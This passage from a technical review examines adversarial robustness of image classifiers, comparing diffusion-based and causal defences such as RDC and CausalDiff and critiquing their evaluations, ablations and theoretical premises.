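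Averaging the purifier's gradient over all noise levels, instead of drawing one level per step, made the defence less robust, even though it should give a better estimate. RDC's ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 73.24%. When an ordinary WideResNet classified the purified images, accuracy fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. Chen and colleagues think random noise levels smooth the classifier's response. Random levels may also make the attack less effective, although RDC seems to depend on them much less than the WideResNet does.

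To reduce the number of network passes, Chen and colleagues calculate the error at every noise level instead of sampling levels at random, and draw one noise sample at each. Drawing more samples, or sharing one between classes, did not help. Skipping noise levels hardly affected clean accuracy but clearly lowered robust accuracy, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how far one can reduce computation.

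They also removed the factor K. A standard network predicts the noise for one label at a time, but their "multi-head" version has a wider last layer that predicts it for all classes at once, so classifying an image takes T passes however many classes there are. Training this network in the usual way gave only about 60% clean accuracy, even though its generated images were as good as the standard model's. Its noise predictions for different classes were almost identical. A model can generate good images and still classify badly because the differences between classes contribute so little to the training loss.

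Training the same network to classify directly, with the cross-entropy loss, gave 82.48% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the network lost its ability to denoise. The architecture and the random noise were the same, so neither can be the source of the diffusion classifier's robustness. The result also shows that the attack works on at least one network of this type.

The successful approach was distillation, which trains the multi-head network to copy a standard model's predictions for every class. With this network, RDC took 1.43 seconds per image instead of 9.86. Accuracy fell from 80.07% to 75.67% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 84.76% to 82.03% under ℓ2 attacks, although Chen and colleagues describe RDC's robustness as intact.

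**Adaptive attacks and gradient checks.** An attacker can differentiate through the diffusion classifier directly, but the main attack on RDC relies on BPDA for the purification. Besides the one-step comparison with exact gradients, Chen and colleagues ran several other checks:

- A second attack looked for adversarial examples that the model already denoises well, so that purification would leave them alone. It added the denoising error to the loss with a weight of 0, 1 or 10 and counted a success at any weight. RDC was 77.54% accurate, against 75.67% under the main attack. A weight of 0 should roughly reproduce the main attack, so the combination ought to have been at least as strong.
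- An attack that imitates the class scores of a clean image from another class left accuracy at 90.04%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 89.85%. It evidently achieved nothing.
- Repeated gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%. Averaging over one, five or ten draws gave the same accuracy, 68.75% on 64 images.
- The gradients were about as large as those of adversarially trained networks, so they had not vanished.

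The last two checks make it unlikely that the attack failed because of randomness or tiny gradients, but they don't show that the gradients were correct. BPDA ignores the purifier's curvature in the same way each time, so its gradients can be consistent but wrong. The 35.94% for the diffusion classifier alone is therefore more reliable than the further 44 points that purification adds, which depend on BPDA.

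### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

Researchers have also studied which features generative classifiers use. Some features are shortcuts, meaning that they correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can do well by recognising gender instead.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets with known shortcut problems. The datasets include Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds; Camelyon, tissue slides from several hospitals; FMoW, satellite images; and CivilComments, online comments. The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and a language model for comments. They trained every model from scratch and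 chose settings without looking at the shifted data. The baselines included ordinary training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

The table's shifted accuracy is measured on slides from a new hospital for Camelyon, and on the group with the lowest accuracy for the other datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Usual data, ordinary | Usual data, generative | Shifted, ordinary | Shifted, best baseline | Shifted, generative |
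|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best under every shift, though its lead on CelebA was only half a point and it lost almost eleven points on the usual comments. Larger discriminative networks did not close the gap, and neither did training a discriminative language model to predict both the comments and their labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that a discriminative network stops learning from an example once it can use a shortcut to classify it confidently, whereas a generative model has to keep learning the rest of the image. In line with this, the discriminative model's gradients on typical comments soon shrank towards zero, while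 the generative model's did not.

They also studied a toy problem with one reliable feature, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many features that are pure noise. The generative method, linear discriminant analysis, fits a Gaussian to each class. It put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression, because it favours features that vary little within a class.

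That preference helps against shortcuts but can make a classifier easier to attack. Suppose one feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a second averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The second is more reliable because its class averages are 20 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 for the first. Linear discriminant analysis divides the difference between the averages by the variance, which gives weights of 8 and 20,000. For a typical image of the positive class, the log-odds are 8 + 200 = 208. An attacker can reverse the prediction by lowering the second feature by just over 0.01, which is less than three of a pixel's 256 levels. Lowering the first feature by the same amount would reduce the log-odds by less than 0.1.

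A change of hospital or background alters features that occur naturally, and usually leaves the reliable ones unchanged. An attacker can alter any feature, including the reliable ones, and will choose whichever moves the prediction most within the perturbation budget. A classifier can therefore avoid shortcuts completely and still fail under attack. Li, Kumar and Pathak note that adversarial robustness has not carried over to natural shifts, and the example above shows that robustness to natural shifts can also fail to carry over to attacks. They list Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier among those with improved adversarial robustness, although its accuracy under attack was zero.

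### Frozen diffusion features

Using a diffusion model only as a source of features takes less computation. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, add noise to an image, run it once through a diffusion model trained without labels, and take the activations from one of the network's blocks. They keep the diffusion model fixed and train a small classifier head, either a single linear layer or a single attention layer, on these activations. This classifier is discriminative and doesn't compare how well different classes fit the image.

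The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for three of these classifiers, all using the eighth block. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack includes.

| Head and noise step | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 | 81.00 | 60.64 | 59.55 | 4.00 |
| Linear, 30 | 77.00 | 49.19 | 40.93 | 5.00 |
| Attention, 90 | 73.00 | 39.43 | 44.38 | 56.00 |

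AutoAttack reduces the linear heads' accuracy to 5% or less, although the PGD results alone would suggest that they are fairly robust. The attention head's 56% under AutoAttack can't be right as a measure of robustness. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack in the set, so its figure should not be higher than the one for APGD on the same images. Differences in the test images or in the random noise might explain the discrepancy, but the lower PGD figure of 39.43% is the safer upper bound on the head's robustness. On ImageNet, a linear head was 61.9% accurate on clean images and 46.3% under PGD, but that attack took only ten steps.

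The linear heads' results agree with the multi-head experiment of Chen and colleagues, in which training with cross-entropy left no robustness. That training changed the whole network, so the loss of robustness might have come from damage to its features. Here the diffusion model stayed fixed, and AutoAttack could still exploit a single linear layer on top of it.

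## What it means to classify by the causes of the label

A generative classifier compares how well each class fits the whole image, including the sky behind an airplane or the dirt on a road sign. Causal defences try to ignore such details. They separate the factors that determine the label from the other factors that produced the image, and predict from the first group.

### A causal model of a traffic sign

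A structural causal model lists some variables and states which of them produce which others. Take a photograph X of a traffic sign with label Y. The label-causative factor S consists of the sign's shape and symbol. The other factor, Z, consists of the lighting, the background and the wear on the paint. S fixes the label, or at least the probability of each label, while S and Z together produce the image:

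Y = g(S), X = f(S, Z) + noise.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, call one variable a cause of another if intervening to change the first may change the second, but intervening on the second does not change the first. Repainting a 30 sign as an 80 changes both the label and the photograph, while dimming the light changes only the photograph. Changing the photograph itself changes neither the sign nor the label. In their example, a broken camera sensor spoils the picture but does not affect how the photographer labels the scene. The model therefore has arrows from S to Y and from both S and Z to X, but none from X to Y.

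S and Z can still be correlated. Signs with a low speed limit often have houses behind them, so a classifier can use the houses to predict the limit. Liu and colleagues assume that only the joint distribution of S and Z varies from place to place, while f and g stay the same. A classifier that relies on S alone should then keep working where the houses are missing.

A learned representation is disentangled if one part of it depends only on S and the other only on Z. S is identifiable if every model that reproduces the distribution of images and labels must recover it, up to a change of coordinates. If S is not identifiable, two models can fit the data equally well while one of them mixes the houses into its version of S.

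### Recovering S from data

Liu and colleagues prove that S is identifiable from a single training distribution under the following conditions:

- The image is a smooth function of S and Z plus independent noise, and no two combinations of S and Z give the same noise-free image.
- Different values of S give different label probabilities, so S contains nothing irrelevant to the label.
- The model matches the true distribution of images and labels exactly, which presupposes unlimited data.
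- The log-density of S and Z is bounded, along with its first two derivatives. This rules out a fixed relation between them. If every desk stood in an office and every bed in a bedroom, nobody could tell from the data whether "desk" names the furniture or the room.
- The noise in the image is either vanishingly small or of a suitable type, such as Gaussian.

The proof relies on Z varying even when S stays the same. If the learned S contained part of Z, this variation would make the estimate of S noisier and the predictions worse, and the model would no longer match the data.

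The theorem does not guarantee full disentanglement, because the learned Z may still contain part of S, although the learned S contains nothing of Z. CausalDiff's training encourages statistical independence between S and Z, but Liu and colleagues note that independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for identification. The change of coordinates must be continuous and invertible, which preserves information but not distances. This matters for robustness because a small change in the true S can be a large change in the learned one.

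In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the causal model and an ordinary network on handwritten zeros and ones, with the zeros shifted about five pixels one way and the ones shifted as far the other way. On centred test digits, the ordinary network was 42.9% accurate, worse than guessing, and the causal model was 81.4% accurate. On test digits with small random shifts, the figures were 47.8% and 61.7%. The causal model had learned more about shape, but it recovered S only in part, even with two simple shapes.

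### Four premises

The argument that causal classification should resist attacks has four premises:

1. S determines the label.
2. A model can learn S from data.
3. A small perturbation barely changes the true S.
4. The network's estimate of S is as stable as S itself.

For traffic signs, S determines the label almost by design. The link is less clear in photographs of objects. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell markedly for many classes, but for others it hardly changed or even rose. The background isn't a cause of the label, since a boat on a lawn is still a boat, but it is evidence about S when the object is hard to make out, and a classifier that ignores it then will make more mistakes.

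Whether a model can learn S depends on conditions that nobody can check for photographs, because nobody observes the true S and Z. In the CausalDiff paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem and call its conditions mild. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that matches the true distribution exactly, while the training set has 50,000 images and no trained network matches exactly. The theorem is a good reason to try the approach, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will learn S.

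The claim that perturbations barely change the true S is the safest of the four, because editing a photograph does not change the sign in the street. The exceptions are changes so large that people would see a different sign, which the usual budgets are meant to exclude. But the claim is safe only because S is outside the image, where the attacker cannot change it. This also means the classifier cannot observe S directly and has to estimate it from the pixels.

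That makes the fourth premise the weakest, because the attacker targets the estimate. Take the two features from the linear discriminant example in the previous section, and suppose that both are traces of a single number S, positive for one class and negative for the other:

x₁ = S + noise with a standard deviation of 0.5,

x₂ = 0.01·S + noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

There is no Z to cause confusion, and the defender knows both formulas exactly. The most accurate estimate weights each trace by its precision:

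Ŝ = (4x₁ + 10,000x₂) / 104.

If both traces have their average values for S = 1, lowering x₂ by 0.0104, the same small change that defeated linear discriminant analysis, reduces Ŝ from 1 to 0, although S is still 1. An estimate based on x₁ alone would hardly change, but its typical error would be 0.5 instead of 0.1, so training on clean images would not favour it.

So even perfect knowledge of the causal model does not make the estimate robust. CausalDiff's test on toy data fits this: separating S from Z hardly changed how far PGD moved the vector used for prediction (a cosine distance of 0.27, versus 0.29 without the separation). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes reliance on causal mechanisms as a unified defence against changes in the data and deliberate attacks. This is plausible for a new scanner or hospital, which mostly alters Z, but for an attacker it assumes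 the fourth premise.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

Real photographs contain features like x₂. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function h that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · h(x) ] > 0,

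and robustly useful if it stays correlated with the label under attack:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · h(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To test whether such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and changed the label to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, but the network reached 63.3% when they had chosen the target classes at random, and 43.7% when each original class always received the same wrong label.

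The 43.7% result is more convincing. With random targets, the perturbations can add a little visible evidence for the new label, and the network can learn from that. With fixed targets, the visible object is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the test. The network must have learned largely from the perturbations, and what it learned also holds for unaltered photographs.

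Strictly speaking, these features do not cause the label. No function of the image does, not even the visible outline of a symbol, because the causal model has no arrow from X to Y. What matters for a defence is which hidden factor the features reflect.

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) take non-robust features to reflect Z. On this view, the network has learned a spurious correlation between the label and the style of the image, and a model that isolates S would ignore it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they are real effects of S that an attacker can forge, and a causal model should use them as evidence.

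People still see a dog after the attack. Both views predict this because the attacker has changed only the picture of the nose, so people's judgements can't show which view is right. If any non-robust features are effects of S, separating S from Z will not remove the vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are as real as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. It argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes another group of adversarial examples, which it calls adversarial bugs, that do not directly use predictive features and come from blind spots in one network's weights. A causal defence can have such blind spots too, since it also uses a network to infer S.

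### Earlier causal defences

The estimate in the two-trace example becomes far more stable if the model allows for tampering. If the defender assumes that someone may have added a random shift with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each trace, the best estimate is about (4x₁ + 99x₂)/5, and lowering x₂ by 0.0104 moves it only from 1 to 0.79. But the defender has to decide in advance what tampering to expect, and most earlier causal defences make an assumption of this kind.

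*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) introduces CAMA, a variational autoencoder in which the label, a variable M for manipulations such as shifts and rotations, and other factors such as handwriting style all cause the image. In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, neither the label nor the image causes the other. CAMA is trained on clean images with M set to zero. For a test image, it infers M and the other factors, then uses Bayes' rule to find the label. It can also fine-tune the parts that handle M on unlabelled test images. With vertically shifted digits, fine-tuning on 1% of the shifted test images was enough to learn the shift.

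CAMA was more robust on MNIST than an ordinary network under PGD and a one-step gradient attack, and fine-tuning added 20 to 40 points. But CAMA assumes that the manipulation does not depend on the class, whereas a gradient attack depends on both the class and the network's weights. The paper acknowledges that its design excludes such attacks. CAMA also scales poorly. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.19% in the CausalDiff comparison.

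CausalAdv makes the perturbation depend on the image, the label and the network's weights, which describes a white-box attacker much better. In its model, content causes both the label and the image, while style affects only the image. Content and style are independent, but they become correlated once the image is known. For example, a dark stroke on a sign could be part of the symbol or a streak of dirt, so learning that it is dirt makes some symbols less likely. A network can learn such associations between style and label, and an attacker can exploit them.

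CausalAdv trains the network to predict the right label for both clean and adversarial images, with a second loss that does the same using a representation of style. This is close to ordinary adversarial training, as the paper acknowledges. It also assumes small, norm-bounded perturbations that leave the style almost unchanged, so its assumptions do not cover an attack that adds fog. DICE, published by Ren and colleagues in 2022, looks for features that stay the same across domains and attacks, and it also trains on adversarial examples. As with ADBM, attacks like those used in training do not count as unseen for either defence.

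**CausalIB.** Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, avoid adversarial training. An information bottleneck trains a network to keep what its features reveal about the label and discard as much as possible of what else they reveal about the image. CausalIB adds an instrumental variable, a source of variation that is independent of style and affects the output only through the features. Its instrument is Gaussian noise r added to the features. If the output is a·(features) + b·(style), subtracting the outputs for two noise draws cancels the style term:

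a = (output₁ − output₂) / (features₁ − features₂).

The training loss penalises differences between the values of a from different draws. This assumes a linear relation. Because the output is the network's own prediction, the method measures what causes the prediction, which may differ from what causes the true label. The method probably acts as a smoothness penalty.

CausalIB does not assume a particular attack, but its robustness is limited. On MNIST it was 53.71% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 41.84% for a plain information bottleneck and 69.84% for adversarial training. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the figures were 14.06%, 3.98% and 41.87%. Hua and colleagues mention evidence that bottleneck methods can obscure gradients, so a stronger attack might lower their accuracy further.

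**Work from 2025 and 2026**

Luo and colleagues' HICAT adjusts how much a network relies on the background. Some forms of adversarial training alter images to make the network more confident in the right label, then train it to give similar outputs on attacked images. Luo and colleagues found that this confidence often comes from the background. HICAT covers the object with noise, measures how strongly the background alone supports the right class, and trains a small network to predict this for each image. It then uses this prediction to set how much of the background's contribution to remove, whereas an earlier version removed all of it. HICAT outperformed comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it still trains on ℓ∞ attacks.

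*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2025) starts from certified defences, which prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a prediction. That size often shrinks when the images come from a new domain, which the paper attributes to spurious correlations. The certificate assumes only a limit on the size of the perturbation, whatever algorithm produced it. The causal part only has to keep predictions correct and confident in the new domain, so the estimate of S does not have to withstand an attacker on its own.

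## CausalDiff, a classifier that separates label-relevant features

Zhang and colleagues presented CausalDiff at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It builds a diffusion model around the causal model described above, in which the label-causative factor S determines the label, and S and Z together produce the image. To classify an image, CausalDiff purifies it, searches for the values of S and Z that best explain the purified image, and predicts the label from S alone. CausalDiff does not train on attacks or assume how an image might be tampered with, so its estimate of S has to withstand attacks it has not seen.

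### Architecture

CausalDiff has an encoder, a denoising network and a classifier. The encoder takes an image x and outputs two vectors, s and z, as first estimates of S and Z. The denoising network receives the noisy image x_t, the noise level t and both vectors, and predicts the noise. The classifier receives only s. The encoder and the classifier use a WideResNet-70-16 as their backbone.

The two vectors enter the denoising network in different ways. Each layer first normalises its features h, then scales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the noise level:

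h_t = t_scale · norm(h) + t_shift.

CausalDiff follows this with a second scaling and shift:

h_out = z_scale · h_t + s_shift.

One linear layer computes z_scale from z, and another computes s_shift from s, so Z scales the features and S shifts them. Zhang and colleagues reason that a shift can change the direction of a feature vector, and therefore its meaning, whereas scaling works more like the style controls in some image generators.

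This reasoning is only partly convincing. Style controls usually have a separate scale for each channel, so scaling changes the direction too. For example, multiplying (1, 1) by (2, 0.5) gives (2, 0.5). The design may encourage the network to put the object's category in S, but it relies on the training objective to keep label information out of Z.

### The objective

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

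I(A;B) = E[ log( p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ) ].

It is zero if the two are independent. CausalDiff's training tries to make S and Z as informative as possible about the image and the label together, which means raising I(X,Y;S,Z). The derivation has four steps:

1. By definition, I(X,Y;S,Z) = E[ log( p(x,y,s,z) / (p(x,y)·p(s,z)) ) ].
2. The causal model gives p(x,y,s,z) = p(s)·p(z)·p(x given s,z)·p(y given s).
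3. After substitution, one factor is p(s)·p(z)/p(s,z). Its expected logarithm is −I(S;Z).
4. The remaining factor is the product of p(x given s,z)/p(x), p(y given s)/p(y) and p(x)·p(y)/p(x,y). Their expected logarithms are I(X;S,Z), I(Y;S) and −I(X;Y).

The result is

I(X,Y;S,Z) = I(X;S,Z) + I(Y;S) − I(X;Y) − I(S;Z).

I(X;Y) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. Of the other terms, I(X;S,Z) rewards vectors that describe the image well, I(Y;S) rewards an s that predicts the label, and −I(S;Z) penalises information shared between s and z.

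The derivation does not justify the penalty on overlap between S and Z. Step 2 assumes that S and Z are independent, in which case I(S;Z) is already zero. If they are correlated, the joint distribution in step 2 should begin with p(s,z) instead of p(s)·p(z). This cancels the p(s,z) in the denominator, so −I(S;Z) never appears. The term is therefore an added penalty, not a result of maximising mutual information, and it pushes the learned vectors towards the independence that the causal model assumes. It may well help, but experiments have to show that.

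Vectors that described an image completely would also record its unimportant details. Zhang and colleagues therefore cap I(X;S,Z) at a constant. Turning the cap into a penalty with weight λ gives what they call the causal information bottleneck:

I(X;S,Z) + I(Y;S) − I(S;Z) − λ·I(X;S,Z).

The first and last terms contain the same quantity with opposite signs, so one could merge them into (1−λ)·I(X;S,Z). Zhang and colleagues keep them apart because they don't know in advance whether 1−λ should be positive. Neither term can be computed exactly, so training raises a lower bound on the first and lowers an upper bound on the last. The lower bound comes from the diffusion model's denoising error. The upper bound is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over s and z for a given image and a standard normal distribution, which is large when the vectors carry a lot of detail about that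 image.

The loss has one part for each term:

| Part of the loss | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising error, ‖n_θ(x_t, t, s, z) − n‖² | s and z should describe the image | α = 1 |
| Cross-entropy of the label predicted from s | s should determine the label | γ = 0.01 |
| Estimate of I(S;Z) | s and z should be independent | η = 0.00001 |
| KL divergence from a standard normal | s and z should omit unimportant detail | λ = 0.01 |

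The parts have different natural sizes, so the weights don't show how much each one influences training.

A small extra network estimates I(S;Z) by learning to predict s from z. The estimate is the average log-probability that this network assigns to s when s and z come from the same image, minus the average when they come from different images. If z contains no information about s, the two averages are equal. This method, CLUB, gives an upper bound only if the network has learned the real relationship between z and s, so a poor predictor can make the vectors look more independent than they are.

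The penalty on I(S;Z) is CausalDiff's main addition to the objective. Without it, the loss is essentially the one that earlier work on similar causal models took from variational autoencoders. Setting η to zero tests how much the penalty contributes.

### Training in two phases

The first phase trains the encoder and the denoising network on the denoising error alone, so that the encoder learns to represent images in s and z before training uses the labels. The second phase adds the classifier and the CLUB network and trains everything on the full loss. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the first phase lasts 1,440 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the second lasts 560. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues shortened the first phase to 500 epochs to save computation and, for that phase only, added 10,000 images generated by another diffusion model.

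The purification stage needs a denoising network that works without s and z. Zhang and colleagues omit both vectors 10% of the time during training, so a single network learns to denoise with or without them.

### From an image to a label

Classification has three stages.

1. **Purification.** Starting from the input, CausalDiff takes five gradient steps on the pixels to lower the denoising error with s and z hidden. Each step draws one noise sample and one noise level from the first 50. The optimiser is gradient descent with momentum and a step size of 0.1.
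2. **Factor inference.** The encoder computes starting values of s and z from the purified image. CausalDiff then takes ten gradient steps on these two vectors, with a step size of 0.00001, to lower the denoising error with s and z as inputs. Each step averages the error over ten noise levels spread evenly across the whole range.
3. **Classification.** The classifier predicts the label from the final s. CausalDiff discards z.

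The purification stage maximises likelihood using a narrower range of noise levels than Chen and colleagues, who drew from all levels. On the usual schedule of 1,000 levels, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 at level 50 and 0.96 at level 500, while a perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by 0.063. Heavy noise obscures the perturbation, so the denoising error hardly depends on it and the gradient does little to remove it. When Zhang and colleagues compared clean and attacked images, the denoising error separated them better at low noise levels.

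This choice seems to matter a good deal. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, ordinary likelihood maximisation with the same type of diffusion model was 53.32% accurate, while CausalDiff's purification stage followed by a standard classifier reached 74.61%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise levels, but the two purifiers may also differ in other ways, since CausalDiff's denoising network had its own training.

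The factor inference stage resembles the search in analysis by synthesis, but it fits one pair of vectors instead of one code per class. Its compute therefore doesn't grow with the number of classes, unlike a standard diffusion classifier's.

Zhang and colleagues describe this stage as purification at the level of meaning. A purifier such as DiffPure needs a noise level that suits the attack, whereas CausalDiff fits s and z to each image separately. They say the perturbation ends up in Z, which the classifier doesn't use, but nothing in the search directs it there. The search adjusts both vectors to lower a single error, and training included no perturbed images from which the model could have learned to assign perturbations to Z. If the method does resist perturbations, a more likely reason is that the bottleneck leaves s and z too little capacity to encode pixel-level noise, so most of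 the perturbation ends up in neither.

Most of the computing time goes into factor inference. On an A6000 GPU, one CIFAR-10 image takes the following time:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 4.97 |
| CausalDiff without purification | 4.62 |
| CausalDiff without factor inference | 0.29 |
| DiffPure | 2.22 |
| WideResNet-70-16 alone | 0.011 |

CausalDiff takes about 450 times as long as a plain classifier and a little over twice as long as DiffPure. Zhang and colleagues count one network evaluation per gradient step, for a total of 16 including the final classification. This count understates the computation because each factor inference step evaluates the denoising network at ten noise levels. Consistent with this, a factor inference step takes about eight times as long as a purification step.

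Zhang and colleagues name slow inference as a limitation. They also note that CausalDiff must be trained from scratch, so it cannot be added to an existing classifier, and suggest a plug-in version as future work.

### The toy experiment

Before building the full model, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 2,000 artificial data points that follow the causal model exactly. For each point, they drew two vectors, s and z, of eight random numbers each, joined them, and multiplied the result by a random matrix to get x. They then scored each point with a random weighted sum of the numbers in s and gave the label 1 to points that scored above the median.

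The CausalDiff paper compared a small discriminative network, a generative classifier and two causal models. One causal model explained both x and the label with a single hidden vector v, and the other separated s from z. Both inferred their hidden vectors at test time. The attack was PGD with 100 steps under an ℓ∞ budget. The margin in the table is the estimated size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct prediction.

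| Model | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | Drop in the true label's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0.38 | 2.14 | 0.81 |
| Generative | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Causal, one vector | 5.30 | 9.58 | 0.32 |
| Causal, s and z separate | 6.28 | 10.64 | 0.22 |

The discriminative network had the highest clean accuracy but fell to 0% at a budget of 1.2. The generative classifier had the lowest clean accuracy and lost little of it under attack. At a budget of 6.4, the causal model was 71.8% accurate with separate vectors and 61.4% with a single one. Separation therefore seems to help, but the causal model had most of its advantage over the discriminative network without it.

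The accuracy of 71.8% suggests that PGD failed to find perturbations that exist. In this toy world x contains no noise, so changing x in the right way changes s itself, and with it the correct label. If the entries of the random matrix come from a standard normal distribution, moving s by one standard deviation towards the other class changes most coordinates of x by less than 2 and nearly all by less than 3. With a budget of 6.4, an attacker could then turn more than nine in ten points into genuine members of the other class. A classifier that labels ordinary points well should label most of these altered points with their new class, which counts as a successful attack.

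The step size may be the reason. Zhang and colleagues used steps of 2/255 for a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.05 for a budget of 10, and don't give a step size for 6.4. One hundred steps of 0.05 can move a coordinate by at most 5 from where the attack starts, and one hundred steps of 2/255 by less than 0.8. The experiment may still show that the causal models are harder for this attack than the discriminative network, but it is poor evidence that they resist perturbations of the stated size.

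### Removing one part at a time

The CIFAR-10 ablations show which parts of CausalDiff produce its measured robustness. All figures are accuracies in percent. The AutoAttack budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. "Encoder alone" means that the classifier uses the encoder's s directly, without purification or factor inference.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
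| Complete | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 |
| Without purification | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 |
| Without factor inference | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 |
| Encoder alone | 91.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

The two test-time stages complement each other. Purification adds almost 14 points under the ℓ∞ attack but only about one under ℓ2. Factor inference also helps on clean images. After purification, CausalDiff's own classifier, which uses the inferred s, labels 90.23% of them correctly, compared with 83.20% for a standard classifier. The purifier evidently leaves the object recognisable but changes the image in ways that reduce a standard classifier's accuracy.

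The StAdv results look suspicious. Without purification, the attack did not lower accuracy on the 512 test images, and against the complete version it lowered accuracy by the equivalent of two images. Small spatial shifts may leave the inferred s unchanged, but when a white-box attack never succeeds, the more common cause is a faulty gradient.

The penalty on I(S;Z) makes a smaller difference than either stage. In the version without purification, removing the penalty lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack from 69.14% to 65.04%. The difference is 21 images out of 512, about the size of the sampling error in either figure. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. Removing the penalty also lowered clean accuracy. Larger values of η made the diffusion model collapse, so Zhang and colleagues could not test whether a stronger penalty would help more.

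Even at η = 0, s and z keep their different roles in the denoising network, and only s has to predict the label. The comparison therefore tests the independence penalty rather than separation as a whole. Still, that penalty is the part of the objective that distinguishes CausalDiff from earlier causal models, and it accounts for about four of the 69 points.

In this experiment, the published η of 0.00001 gave the best accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. If Zhang and colleagues chose η for that reason, the attack was not fully unseen, because they used it to set a parameter of the defence, as with DiffPure's noise level.

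The encoder's result is the most informative about the causal idea. The encoder learned s with the full objective, including the independence penalty and the bottleneck, and it has the highest clean accuracy in the table. Its accuracy under attack is zero, the same as that of an undefended network. Learning to separate label-causative features therefore did not make those features robust, and the fourth premise of the causal argument, that the estimate of S is as stable as S itself, fails completely for the encoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the encoder models the surroundings of each image imprecisely. CausalDiff was robust only when it optimised the image, the vectors or both at test time.

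Visualisations of the learned vectors also leave it uncertain whether CausalDiff separates label-relevant features from the rest. Zhang and colleagues plotted s and z for 5,000 test images in two dimensions. The s vectors clustered by class, with some overlap between cats, dogs and birds, while the z vectors did not. But clusters in s were to be expected, because CausalDiff is trained to make s predict the label and the plot included only images it had classified correctly. A better test of z would be to train a new classifier to predict the label from it. Images generated from each vector are more informative. For a picture of a brown horse's head, s alone produced a generic horse, while z kept details such as the colour. This suggests that the separation works to some extent on clean images, but it doesn't show whether CausalDiff resists attacks.

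### What the refinement of s might be doing

Without purification, CausalDiff differs from the encoder only in its ten steps of factor inference, which appear to raise accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 69.14%. These steps start from the encoder's s for the attacked image, and an attacker can push that s into a wrong class for any test image. To recover the right label, the steps must move s back across the decision boundary.

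These steps may not move s far enough. If the gradient is constant and the momentum is 0.9, a common choice, ten steps of size 0.00001 move s by about 0.0004 times the gradient. The gradient would then need a length in the thousands to move s by a distance of 1. For comparison, the bottleneck keeps the entries of s roughly on the scale of a standard normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues report neither the size of the gradient nor how far s moves.

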